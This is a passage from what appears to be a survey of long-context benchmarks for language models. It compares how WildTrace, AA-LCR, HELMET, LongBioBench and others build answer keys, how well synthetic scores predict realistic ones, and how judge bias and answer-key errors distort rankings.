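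A low rank on WildTrace is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the size of the context window probably matters a great deal in the lower half of the ranking. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 with a window of a million tokens, scored 60.4%, while the newer GPT-5.1 scored 42.1%. GPT-5.1's predecessor, GPT-5, accepts about 272,000 tokens, and more than half of WildTrace's questions concern documents longer than 256,000. If GPT-5.1 has a similar limit, it could not have read many of the documents in full. Some low scores may also reflect missing answers. The three judges' averages come to about 64%, but the 18 published scores average 56%, which could happen if missing answers received a zero without being judged.

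The top six models show the same gap between counterfactual questions (64%) and intersection questions (85%), so window size does not explain why counterfactual questions were so much harder. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning involved. A counterfactual question requires a model to keep the real and imagined courses of events apart and change only what follows from the difference, while an intersection question requires it to collect clues that all point to the same answer.

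The form of the questions is another possible explanation. The answer to an intersection question is usually one name. The question about Isabella and Captain Tilney calls for every documented outcome that would have been different, with quotations. A reader of *Northanger Abbey* could defend many lists, but the rubric gives credit only for the items on its own list. Some counterfactual questions also require no imagining, such as one about what two narrators say would have happened.

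Many intersection questions quote the document, which makes their evidence easier to find. One asks for the person who "adroitly slipped her feet out of the snowy shoes", and a search for "snowy shoes" leads straight to her. Modarressi and colleagues had already warned in the NoLiMa paper that questions about long real documents can share wording with the text in this way. WildTrace's evidence is natural, but language models wrote its questions, and few readers would ask them.

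There seem to be no published scores for newer models yet. As of August 2026, no model page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, cited Chen and colleagues. The leading laboratories have released several stronger models since the 75.3% result, so that score is probably well below what is now possible.

### What the evidence record may leave out

Someone has to find the evidence in a real document before recording it, and in WildTrace a language model did most of the searching. The model may have overlooked a passage that supports a different or better answer. Reviewers read the selected passages and the surrounding text, because a person would need about 80 hours to read a million tokens at the speed given in the survey by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. They could therefore catch a fact that the source does not support much more easily than one that the model had missed.

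To write the rubric for each question, Chen and colleagues gave several models all the evidence and kept the facts or structure that the models' answers shared. This removes trivial details, but it may also remove an important point that only one answer included.

The judges cannot correct such omissions because they see the question, rubric and response but not the document. To test the effect, the researchers had one judge mark 124 responses again with the supporting passages. Marks rose by 3.6 points on average, so the usual procedure was not too generous overall. But 6% of the responses lost 20 points or more, in some cases because they had satisfied the rubric while contradicting the evidence. Two experts also marked 60 responses. Their marks correlated with the judges' at about 0.85 and differed from them by 14 points on average. This level of agreement is acceptable for comparing systems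 over 481 questions but poor for judging a single answer. The experts started from marks drafted by a model, which may have increased the agreement.

Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, come from the companies behind the two leading systems. Chen and colleagues checked whether the third judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, favoured other Qwen models and found almost no sign that it did. They report no such check for Claude or Gemini, though even a small preference for models from the judge's own company could change the order of the leading systems.

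The collection also contains only accident reports and fiction. Most of the leading models scored similarly on the two, which is mildly reassuring, but both are carefully edited narratives. A company's chats and tickets may never explain what happened, because no author makes sure that they do.

### Does natural evidence make a test harder?

WildTrace is difficult, but its scores do not show that natural evidence is the reason. The way its questions were selected would alone make it hard, because the checks remove questions that a model can answer from memory, from one clue or from passages close together. Applying the same checks to a test with planted facts would probably make that test harder too.

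Comparisons with other benchmarks are inconclusive. GPT-5.4 scored 62.2% on WildTrace, well above the 47.9 that Sandlund measured on OOLONG's longest assembled texts. The scoring and the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show that synthetic text is harder, but it does show that models don't always handle synthetic text well and then fail on real documents.

A fair experiment would keep the facts and questions the same and change only where the evidence comes from. For the pipeline question, a researcher could remove the passages about the drip and the valve from the report and insert rewritten versions elsewhere, the same distance apart as the originals. If models answered more accurately with the inserted passages, their style or placement would have helped. If accuracy stayed the same, planted facts would be a reasonable substitute, at least for this kind of question. Until someone runs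 this experiment, the criticism of planted facts is plausible, but its effect on accuracy is unmeasured.

### Two other routes to a gold answer

Two other benchmarks built on real documents rely more on people. For *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from WildTrace's, had language models draft questions for people to correct. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, hired students to write the questions for its Long Context Reasoning test, AA-LCR.

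| | WildTrace | LongBench Pro | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 481 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Usual length of text, in tokens | up to a million | 8,000 to 256,000 | about 100,000 |
| Who drafts the questions | language models | language models | students |
| Who checks them | language models, then reviewers | annotators, then experts | people who try to answer them |
| How answers are marked | three language models with a rubric | fixed formulas | one language model |

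For each document in LongBench Pro, five leading models drafted candidate questions with answers, explanations and worked solutions. An annotator chose the best candidate and corrected it, or moved on to another document if none was good enough. The team then collected answers from five models, and two annotators used them to check whether the gold answer had left anything out. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the gold answers were fully correct.

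Chen, Wu and colleagues also compared this division of labour with people and models working alone. They made questions from the same 50 documents in all three ways, and three experts rated the results from 0 to 1. Joint work scored 0.96, people alone 0.95 and models alone 0.90. The lead over people alone is too small to mean much, but the difference in time is large. The time people needed alone rose steeply as documents got longer, while the time for joint work rose slowly. People tended to leave out parts of an answer, while models tended to invent them. People working alone scored lowest of the three on correctness, so human annotation isn't automatically the safer choice for long texts.

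Some LongBench Pro tasks have answers that are already known, so nobody has to search the text for them. One gives the model an article cut into nine shuffled parts and asks for the right order, which the original article supplies. Another asks for product reviews sorted by their number of votes. These tasks use natural text and still have answer keys as reliable as RIKER's, but this works only for questions that existing information, such as the original order or the vote counts, can answer.

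The five drafting models are among the six highest-scoring models on the benchmark. They may have benefited from answers phrased in their own way, but annotators counted a question as challenging only if at least one of the five got it wrong, which works against them. The net effect is unknown. The leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.5 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of 256,000, so length mattered little for this model too.

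AA-LCR has 30 sets of company reports, legal papers, government consultations and similar documents, which would take one person about 240 hours to read. More than a dozen undergraduates wrote or tested its questions. Each question had to require information from several documents and be too hard for three weaker models. People who hadn't written the questions typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt. Artificial Analysis kept a question only if at least one tester had answered it correctly, and reports that testers usually agreed with the official answer once they saw it.

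That validation missed errors in the official answers. In September 2026, version 1.1 corrected the answers to 16 of the 100 questions, according to the methodology page of Artificial Analysis. A tester who makes the same mistake as the question's writer appears to confirm the wrong answer, and testers who have just failed a hard question may accept the official answer too readily. The judge could not have caught these errors, because it compares a response with the official answer and is not given the documents. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at launch, 69%, but some of its answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

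By November 2026, Kimi K3 had the best score on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, at 88.7%. The rise is due to better models, but also to the corrected answers and a new judge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for AA-LCR and two other tests in August, the same models scored slightly higher. In October the company dropped AA-LCR from its main index.

Another company, Mercor, has written 89 more tasks of the same kind. The highest score on Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* is 74.4%, compared with 82.8% on the 100 public questions, according to Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*. The new tasks may be harder, or the public ones may have been in the models' training data. It is difficult to tell which, because people have to write and check every new question about real documents and may not make it as hard as the public ones.

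## HELMET and LongBioBench: whether synthetic scores predict other results

Model developers often test with planted facts and assume that the results carry over to real documents. If that assumption is right, a model that ranks high on planted facts should also rank high on realistic tasks, such as summarising a court case or answering questions about a novel.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Suppose five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

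ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank differences here are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, ignoring signs. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

With only five models, 0.8 is weak evidence. There are 120 ways to rank five models, and 8 of them agree with the first ranking at least this well, so two unrelated tests would reach 0.8 about one time in 15. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping two models half a point apart counts as much as swapping two models 40 points apart.

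### HELMET: needle scores beside realistic tasks

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*. The final version, published in 2025, covers 59 models and five text lengths, from about 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. All of the models are now history, but the relations between the tests are still informative. HELMET has seven categories of task:

| Category | What the model has to do |
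|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Find planted values among similar ones |
| Retrieval-based questions (RAG) | Answer a factual question from Wikipedia passages |
| Citations | Write a longer answer and cite the passages that support it |
| Re-ranking | List the ten passages most relevant to a query |
| Many-shot learning | Learn to label short texts from a long series of examples |
| Long-document questions | Answer questions about novels and film scripts |
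| Summaries | Summarise novels and legal cases |

Yen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between task scores across 35 models at the longest length. The original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any realistic task, and the correlations for RULER's average score stayed below 0.85. Within RULER, the tasks that surround the needle with other needles predicted realistic results better than those that surround it with essays. The retrieval-based questions were better predictors than either.

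Those questions are themselves a planted-fact test. For three of the four question sets, Yen and colleagues insert the passage containing the answer at six evenly spaced positions, among passages that a search engine ranks as relevant but that lack the answer. The method resembles Kamradt's, except that the needle and the haystack both come from Wikipedia and cover similar subjects. HELMET is therefore stronger evidence against easy haystacks than against planting facts. Part of the advantage may also come from the similarity between answering a question from Wikipedia passages and answering one about a novel.

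Scores on the realistic tasks don't agree well with one another either. At the longest length, the small model Ministral-8B scored 84.4 on many-shot learning and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1, but on long-document questions Ministral-8B scored 25.0 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 57.3. Because the order of the two models reverses, no single test could predict both results.

### Saturated tests and mixed groups of models

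Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks poor predictors, which seems harsh for correlations that may reach 0.8. One reason for the verdict is saturation, which occurs when nearly every model gets full marks. These are the scores of six models at the longest length:

| Model | Original needle test | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 93.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
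| GPT-4o mini | 100.0 | 80.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 86.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 75.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 81.3 | 47.0 |

Five models tie on the needle test, although their HELMET scores differ by up to 17 points. The tied scores can't show which of these models is better, so any correlation between the two tests depends on the only model that failed the needle test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranks second on HELMET. It scored 91.0 on HELMET's harder recall tasks at the same length, so its low needle score probably wasn't caused by difficulty finding a sentence.

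RULER separates the six models but ranks them differently from HELMET. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.14 for this group, or 0.5 without Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The other reason for caution is the range of models compared. If a group includes very weak and very strong models, almost any test will rank the strong ones higher, so the correlation will be high even if the test can't tell two good models apart. The table uses HELMET's published scores to check this. It shows how well two categories predict the ranking on long-document questions, first for all 22 models and then for the 14 that scored above 80 on synthetic recall.

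| Predictor | All 22 models | 14 models with good recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Retrieval-based questions | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Synthetic recall has some value for telling weak models from strong ones, but none for ranking the better ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers the correlations because it often ignored the requested format or refused to answer on copyright grounds. Without it, they are 0.71 across all models and 0.05 among the better ones, which leads to the same conclusion. Yen and colleagues had chosen these recall tasks because they correlated well with realistic ones. Retrieval-based questions remain useful among the better models, which matters because a company choosing a model usually compares several good ones.

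### LongBioBench: a text made of invented biographies

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tried to make a synthetic test that better predicts results on realistic tasks. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, consists entirely of short biographies of invented people. For each person, a program draws a name, date of birth, birthplace, hobby, university, subject of study and city of work, then puts them into sentences such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." At the longest length, the text contains about 1,250 biographies.

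The needle is one of these biographies, so it doesn't stand out by its subject or style. Yang and colleagues call the result coherent, though it reads more like a directory than a connected document, and its uniformity resembles that of RIKER's leases. They can vary the length of the text, the number and position of the biographies needed, the wording, and how many other biographies mention the same kind of fact. There are three groups of tasks:

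| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Find one fact, or several about different people; find facts in reworded or first-person biographies |
| Reasoning | Subtract or rank ages; follow a statement that two people share a birthplace; find two people with a given age difference |
| Trustworthiness | Cite the right biography; say when a fact is missing |

In the missing-fact task, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly when the text contains the fact and declines to answer after the testers remove it. A model that always declines therefore scores zero, which avoids the problem in the Balzac study.

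Yang and colleagues tested 18 models, including three from OpenAI but none from Google or Anthropic. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models scored above 85% on understanding, but no model scored above 66.5% on reasoning. Nearly all the tasks were easy in texts of 2,000 tokens, so most of the failures in longer texts came from the added length and the extra biographies. The exception was finding two people with a given age difference. A longer list contains more correct pairs, and a model needs to find only one, but even at 128,000 tokens no model got more than 30% right.

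Some models found numbers more easily than other facts. InternLM3 and Qwen2.5-7B were better at subtracting two ages than at reporting two facts about different people, because the second task often asked for a hobby or a university. Many needle tests hide a number, so they could overstate how well such models retrieve other kinds of facts.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the surrounding text matters by replacing the other biographies with Graham's essays and comparing how one of their best models scored on each version. On the simplest task, the model scored 7.9 points lower among biographies than among essays. On harder tasks that required several facts, the gap grew to 28.3 and 88.9 points. They conclude that models use the mismatch between needle and haystack as a shortcut.

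The experiment, like Sileo's comparison with essay padding, can't separate that explanation from a simpler one. Replacing the biographies also removes more than a thousand sentences about other people's hobbies and birthplaces, any of which could distract the model. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply as more of the other biographies mentioned the same kind of fact, which favours the simpler explanation. They could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the essays with biographies that never mention that kind of fact.

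### How well LongBioBench agrees with HELMET

Across the 12 models that both benchmarks cover, LongBioBench's scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET's at 128,000 tokens. Their correlation with RULER's was 0.559. These figures do not establish that LongBioBench predicts realistic results better than RULER does, because that would require the correlation between RULER and HELMET for the same 12 models, which Yang and colleagues do not give.

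The figure of 0.853 is also imprecise. Yang and colleagues don't say which kind of correlation it is, but with 12 models the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.96. HELMET's overall score includes synthetic recall, which would raise the correlation somewhat if they used that score. Their models range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, a spread wide enough to produce a high correlation on its own.

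The benchmark may be more useful for following a single model during training. Yang and colleagues tested successive versions of Qwen2.5-7B as its developers extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model's ability to find facts peaked after about 4,000 training steps. Most of its reasoning scores hardly improved, and it became worse at citing sources and indicating that a fact was missing. A needle test alone would have shown the improvement in finding facts but not the declines in other skills.

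### Choosing between similar models

Developers often have to choose between versions of one model. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) test this case directly in *CoPE*. They trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The versions differed only in how they encode the position of each token: the standard method, hard clipping, or the researchers' own method, CoPE. Each cell below gives the three scores in that order. The last column gives the average score on HELMET's realistic tasks, excluding synthetic recall.

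| Length | RULER, one needle | RULER, distracting needles | Realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 99.7 / 99.3 / 99.7 | 96.0 / 89.3 / 99.7 | 41.8 / 39.8 / 48.9 |
| 128,000 | 91.0 / 89.3 / 94.0 | 54.3 / 63.3 / 59.7 | 37.5 / 39.5 / 46.9 |
| 256,000 | 60.5 / 57.0 / 78.5 | 27.0 / 17.7 / 32.3 | 8.5 / 8.9 / 25.7 (summaries and long-document questions only) |

At 64,000 tokens, CoPE and the standard method have practically equal single-needle scores, but CoPE leads by seven points on realistic tasks. On summaries, CoPE scored 30.9 and the standard method 11.1. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks are poor substitutes for realistic ones.

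Their own numbers support a narrower conclusion. At 64,000 tokens, the task with distracting needles ranks the three versions in the same order as the realistic tasks. The single-needle test also ranks the best version first at the two longer lengths, where it is no longer saturated. The synthetic tests are less reliable for the other two methods, and at 128,000 tokens the task with distracting needles ranks the wrong version first. With only three versions of one small model, some agreement could easily be luck.

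*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder needle test that predicted other results much better. Labelled questions were placed in unrelated background texts, and a model had to find the question with the right label and answer it. Across 11 open models, the rank correlation with the average of three realistic benchmarks was 0.95. The needles were as out of place as Kamradt's sandwich, so a test can predict well even with odd-looking needles. Scores ranged from 5% to 74%, so no model was near the top of the scale. But the models were another mixed group, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the test partly measured general ability because they also had to answer the question they found.

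In the same experiment, OOLONG's synthetic half had a correlation of only 0.17 with the realistic benchmarks. A test that is too hard can fail to rank models, as can one that is too easy. Small models may have run out of tokens while counting, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the original OOLONG study.

How well a synthetic test predicts realistic performance may also depend on the realistic task. *TrajLong* (2026) compares five variants of Qwen3-14B, each trained on a different mixture of data. Their rankings on MRCR, a retrieval test, and BrowseComp, a web research task, had a correlation of 0.72, but their MRCR ranking correlated negatively with their rankings on two programming benchmarks. CorpusQA, which requires computing totals across many documents, had a correlation of 0.70 with one of those programming benchmarks. With five variants, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least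 0.7 about one time in eight, and the researchers compared many pairs of tests. The pattern is plausible but would need to be tested on more models.

Synthetic questions can mislead even when the documents are real. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), one search method scored highest on every measure with generated questions, but on questions from actual users it scored 0.527, while a simpler, faster method scored 0.545. The users' questions were short and often depended on information outside the documents. The difference is small, but it would have changed which method a developer chose.

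### What synthetic training data changes inside a model

If planted facts and real documents require the same abilities, a model should use some of the same internal parts for both. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) looked for these shared parts. A model divides its attention among many components called heads, and some, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying from the input. When the model writes a word of its answer, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the same word in the source.

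Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on synthetic and real versions of three tasks, then tested them on the real versions. The table gives Llama 3 8B's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Questions on one passage | Three-step questions | Summary of a Haystack citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Codes and symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
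| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Synthetic training helped, but by very different amounts, and more realistic text was not always better. For questions on one passage, training on the most realistic synthetic version lowered the score to 0.31, below that of a model with no extra training. The small gap in the last column is weak evidence about natural documents, because the "real" data there are documents that Laban and colleagues generated.

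On three-step questions, training Llama 3 8B on real data produced 129 retrieval heads. Training on a realistic synthetic version produced 112 and on a symbolic version 74, and about four fifths of those heads were also among the 129. The more closely a model's retrieval heads matched those from training on real data, the better it did on the real task.

To test whether the shared heads mattered, Zhao and colleagues copied the heads' activity from the model trained on real data into models trained on synthetic data. In the symbolic version of the one-passage task, this raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73, while copying the same number of random heads raised it only to 0.50. Synthetic data had evidently trained the right heads, but less well than real data had. The effect varied, and copying heads sometimes lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the right retrieval heads are "necessary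 (but not sufficient)" for good performance.

The study gives a reason why synthetic tests might sometimes predict real results, but it does not show that they do, because it concerns training. A needle test may, however, use few of the heads that a model needs for citing documents. In Llama 3 8B, the heads for the two question-answering tasks were very similar (0.84 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those for one-passage questions and for citing documents were much less similar (0.44).

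### Does failure on synthetic documents imply failure on real ones?

Roig makes a similar claim about RIKER, that success on its generated documents is necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones. The "not sufficient" part is easy to accept, since models in the filler experiment by Du and colleagues solved fewer problems even when they could recite them. The "necessary" part is a strong claim, because it means that any model that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents. A high correlation would not prove this, since a correlation of 0.8 allows many exceptions. The direct test is to look for models that fail on synthetic documents but do well on real ones, which should not exist if the claim is true.

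HELMET's scores allow a rough version of this test, with needle tasks in place of RIKER. Suppose that passing means more than 80 on synthetic recall and at least 50 on long-document questions:

| | Passes long-document questions | Fails long-document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passes synthetic recall | 8 models | 6 models |
| Fails synthetic recall | 0 models | 8 models |

Roig's claim predicts this pattern. But the pass marks are arbitrary, and lowering the second one to 45 would make GPT-4 an exception. The pattern also disappears with a different realistic task, many-shot learning, where Ministral-8B had one of the better scores (84.4) despite scoring only 12.8 on synthetic recall.

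There are other exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on the original needle test but came second on HELMET. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than guessing on OOLONG's assembled texts but slightly better than GPT-5 nano on the real transcripts. In Jain and Velingker's alphabetical search, scattered decoys sharply lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on random strings but not on natural words. The claim is therefore false as a general rule about synthetic tests. Roig's version could still be true of RIKER, whose documents resemble real ones more than random strings do.

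A property company could test it fairly cheaply because such companies already keep rents, dates and deposits in a database, which would supply the gold answers for their actual leases. RIKER's program could generate a second set of leases from the same database, with the same facts and questions but different text. Researchers would choose pass marks in advance, run a few dozen models of similar strength on both sets, and count the models that failed on the generated leases but passed on the real ones.

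Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, a company that sees a low RIKER score should try the model on its own documents before rejecting it.

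## What the cases share and how each can mislead

Every benchmark in this table compares answers with a record that somebody made, so its scores can be no more reliable than that record.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the text | Where the truth record is | How answers are scored | Chief known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a Haystack | Paul Graham, plus one sentence by the tester | The needle and its depth | Comparison with the needle | The question repeats the needle's words |
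| Summary of a Haystack | Language models | A list of the insights assigned to each document | GPT-4o marks coverage, a program marks citations | The record's error rate is unknown |
| RIKER | A program with templates | A database | A program compares the answer with the database | All collections use the same templates |
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Language models | Gold documents and lists of facts, mostly chosen after the documents existed | GPT-5.4 checks the facts | Some gold documents may be missing |
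| WinSyn | Language models | Daily work logs and locked answers | A language model marks several qualities | "I don't know" can score 0.70 |
| OOLONG, synthetic half | Many people, in public collections of short texts | Labels, dates and user numbers | Exact match, with partial credit for numbers | Output limits affect the ranking |
| OOLONG, real half | Players in an unscripted show | Fans' statistics | Comparison with the statistics | The transcripts may lack some recorded events |
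| WildTrace | Accident investigators and novelists | Evidence found by language models | Three language models with a rubric | The models may have overlooked evidence |
| HELMET | Mostly people, in existing collections | Answers from existing question sets | Different measures for different tasks | One average hides large differences between tasks |
| LongBioBench | A program with set sentences | Each invented person's details | Comparison with those details | The text reads like a directory |

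### How a wrong record lowers a perfect score

Suppose the record lists five documents for a fact, and a perfect system cites every document that really contains it. This is its citation score under the F1 formula from Summary of a Haystack:

| What the documents really contain | Documents cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is in all five and nowhere else | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
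| It is also in an unrecorded sixth | 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One of the five lacks it | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both errors occur | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the answer key lists five documents but omits a sixth that also qualifies, a system that returns all six has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, so F1 = 2 × (5/6) / (5/6 + 1) = 0.91. A weaker system that misses the sixth document scores 1.00, so the error can rank the weaker system first.

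An error rate that hardly matters for questions about single facts can make a benchmark's aggregation questions unreliable, because each answer depends on several facts. If each planted fact is correct with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the ten facts behind an answer are all correct with probability 0.98¹⁰, so a perfect system would score only about 82% on such questions, unless some errors cancelled out. For answers that depend on 60 facts, the figure is about 30%.

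Published benchmarks contain errors on this scale. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of the 100 official answers in AA-LCR, so a perfect system might previously have scored about 84%.

Questions that a model always fails are a good place to look for errors in the test. In *LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026), two small models wrote fictional documents and questions about them, then answered their own questions several times. One model failed 13% of its questions every time, and the other failed 19%. Many of these questions were defective, for example because two documents gave different values for the same detail. An automatic check had confirmed that each answer appeared somewhere in the text but could not detect a conflicting value elsewhere.

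### Do models do better on their own writing?

A wrong answer key can also favour the model that wrote it, because the model may make the same mistake when it takes the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, compared seven models' scores on tests they had generated with their scores on tests written by people. The questions were short and covered mathematics and language understanding. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each score by the average of a group of models. They then estimated how much each possible cause contributed to a model's advantage on its own test:

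| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on its own test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subjects | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

In mathematics, the advantage was about a tenth of the group's average score. The effects of the three causes add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong answers clearly mattered most. This favors tests such as RIKER, whose answers exist before the text does. Wrong answers are a greater risk in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where a model's misreading of a finished document can end up in the answer key.

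Style can matter more when a model writes in a language it handles poorly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text ranked its translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

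The researchers also scored the translations with an independent program, to separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of marking the translations. Each model still ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model also marked the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

The effect mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English, the language of most planted-fact tests. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to more varied writing in English, since each model tended to repeat its own patterns in the other languages. In a separate test with chat questions, however, GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in English, almost the same as in Bemba, so good command of a language doesn't always remove the bias.

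Judges can also favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that judges from the GPT and Claude families tended to score other models in their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers. That preference was small, but about as large as the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

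None of these studies used long documents. RIKER's database would make it easy to test whether models do better on long documents they wrote themselves. Several models could each write leases from the same rows, and every model could then answer the same questions about every set. Because the facts and questions would be the same across sets, any advantage a model had on its own leases would have to come from the writing.

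Templates avoid this problem because no language model writes the text, though one model may still do better than another on a particular template. Another option is to combine tests written by several models. For mathematics tests, Yuan and colleagues first had the models share lists of subjects, reword one another's questions and correct the answers, which lowered the average advantage only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests then cut it to 0.022.

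The advantage was 0.031 with three writing models and 0.008 with seven. Much of the reduction from 0.100 is dilution, since a third of 0.100 is 0.033 and a seventh is 0.014. A model that wrote none of the test may therefore still be at a slight disadvantage.

### Training on the same generator

New documents prevent a model from answering from memory, but a developer can use the same generator to train the model on thousands of similar tests. The names and amounts in the real test would then be new to the model, but the kinds of document and question would be familiar. Comparing results across Roig's four RIKER collections cannot reveal this advantage, because a model trained on the templates would do equally well on all four.

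Developers already train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. Wan and Chen's training data includes long conversations in which a model must reproduce one of several similar replies. They took the task and some of its topics and text formats from MRCR, a public retrieval test, but had the models write new replies. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also bases one training task on MRCR and another on NoLiMa. Such training is legitimate and may teach a useful skill, but a higher score on the original test no longer shows how far that skill extends.

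In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that what models learn from synthetic data can extend quite far. They trained four small models on several kinds of generated task using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. One generator, GSM-Infinite, produces arithmetic word problems of any length. Another, PhantomWiki, produces encyclopedias about invented people, along with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the birdwatcher's friend?"

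Training on each of the generated tasks improved the models' answers to real questions that require several facts. After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model's F1 scores on five real question sets rose by 56% to 131%. These are relative gains, which look larger when a model starts from a low score. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on the generated tasks.

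The training method mattered as much as the data. When Kabra and colleagues instead had the models imitate worked solutions to the generated problems, scores improved on the generated task but not on the real questions. Two models with the same PhantomWiki score could therefore perform very differently on real text, depending on their training.

The texts in that study were short. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 128,000. Of the 3,200 training problems, 1,000 came from GSM-Infinite, 1,000 came from PhantomWiki, and 1,200 concerned real documents. Each cell gives three scores, one before training, one after training that rewarded only correct answers, and one after training that also rewarded copying from relevant passages and penalised copying from others.

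| Model | RULER (planted) | LongBench v2 (mostly natural) | AA-LCR (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.9 → 84.1 → 90.8 | 49.8 → 52.2 → 54.7 | 57 → 59 → 68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6 → 86.4 → 93.9 | 54.0 → 55.4 → 57.6 | 59 → 67 → 70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.0 → 92.1 → 93.3 | 58.6 → 58.2 → 60.0 | 70 → 65 → 72 |

With the full method, scores rose by 15 to 36 points on RULER but by only 1 to 5 on LongBench v2. The training data contained no RULER tasks, so the improvement carried over from one kind of synthetic task to another. Some of the RULER gain probably came from models learning to finish their answers. In one published example, the untrained model used up its output limit copying a list of words from the prompt and never answered. Finishing the answer is a real improvement, but a narrower one than the rise from 54.9 to 90.8 on RULER suggests.

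Training can raise scores more on tests that use real documents than on synthetic ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 examples, some built from existing question sets about real documents. The models' average scores across seven benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 7.2 points. Scores on AA-LCR, which uses real documents, rose by 5.8 to 10.5 points, while scores on GraphWalks, a synthetic test about networks, changed by less than two points in either direction.

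How closely a benchmark resembles the training data explains these results better than whether its text is synthetic. The smallest model gained most on LongReason, whose method the researchers had followed to make one of their training tasks. The other two models gained most on questions from datasets whose training questions the researchers had used, though each gained almost as much on another benchmark.

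The average scores of Wan and Chen's two models on five benchmarks rose by 2.7 and 1.0 points, less than their scores did on new questions from the same generator. Training only on the retrieval conversations lowered the first model's average by 0.8 points, so retrieval practice did not improve its reading in general.

A benchmark's makers could test for this advantage by keeping some templates and question patterns private. If a new model improves much more on the public ones than the private ones, it was probably trained on the generator's output.

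### Comparisons that change several things at once

Many comparisons change several things at once, although synthetic tests should make it easy to change one at a time. RIKER's longer collections also require longer sums, and the two halves of OOLONG differ in both text and questions. Cao, Zou and Wang (2025) point out in *SYNC* that benchmarks often give each task its own text, so a low score may come from the text or the task.

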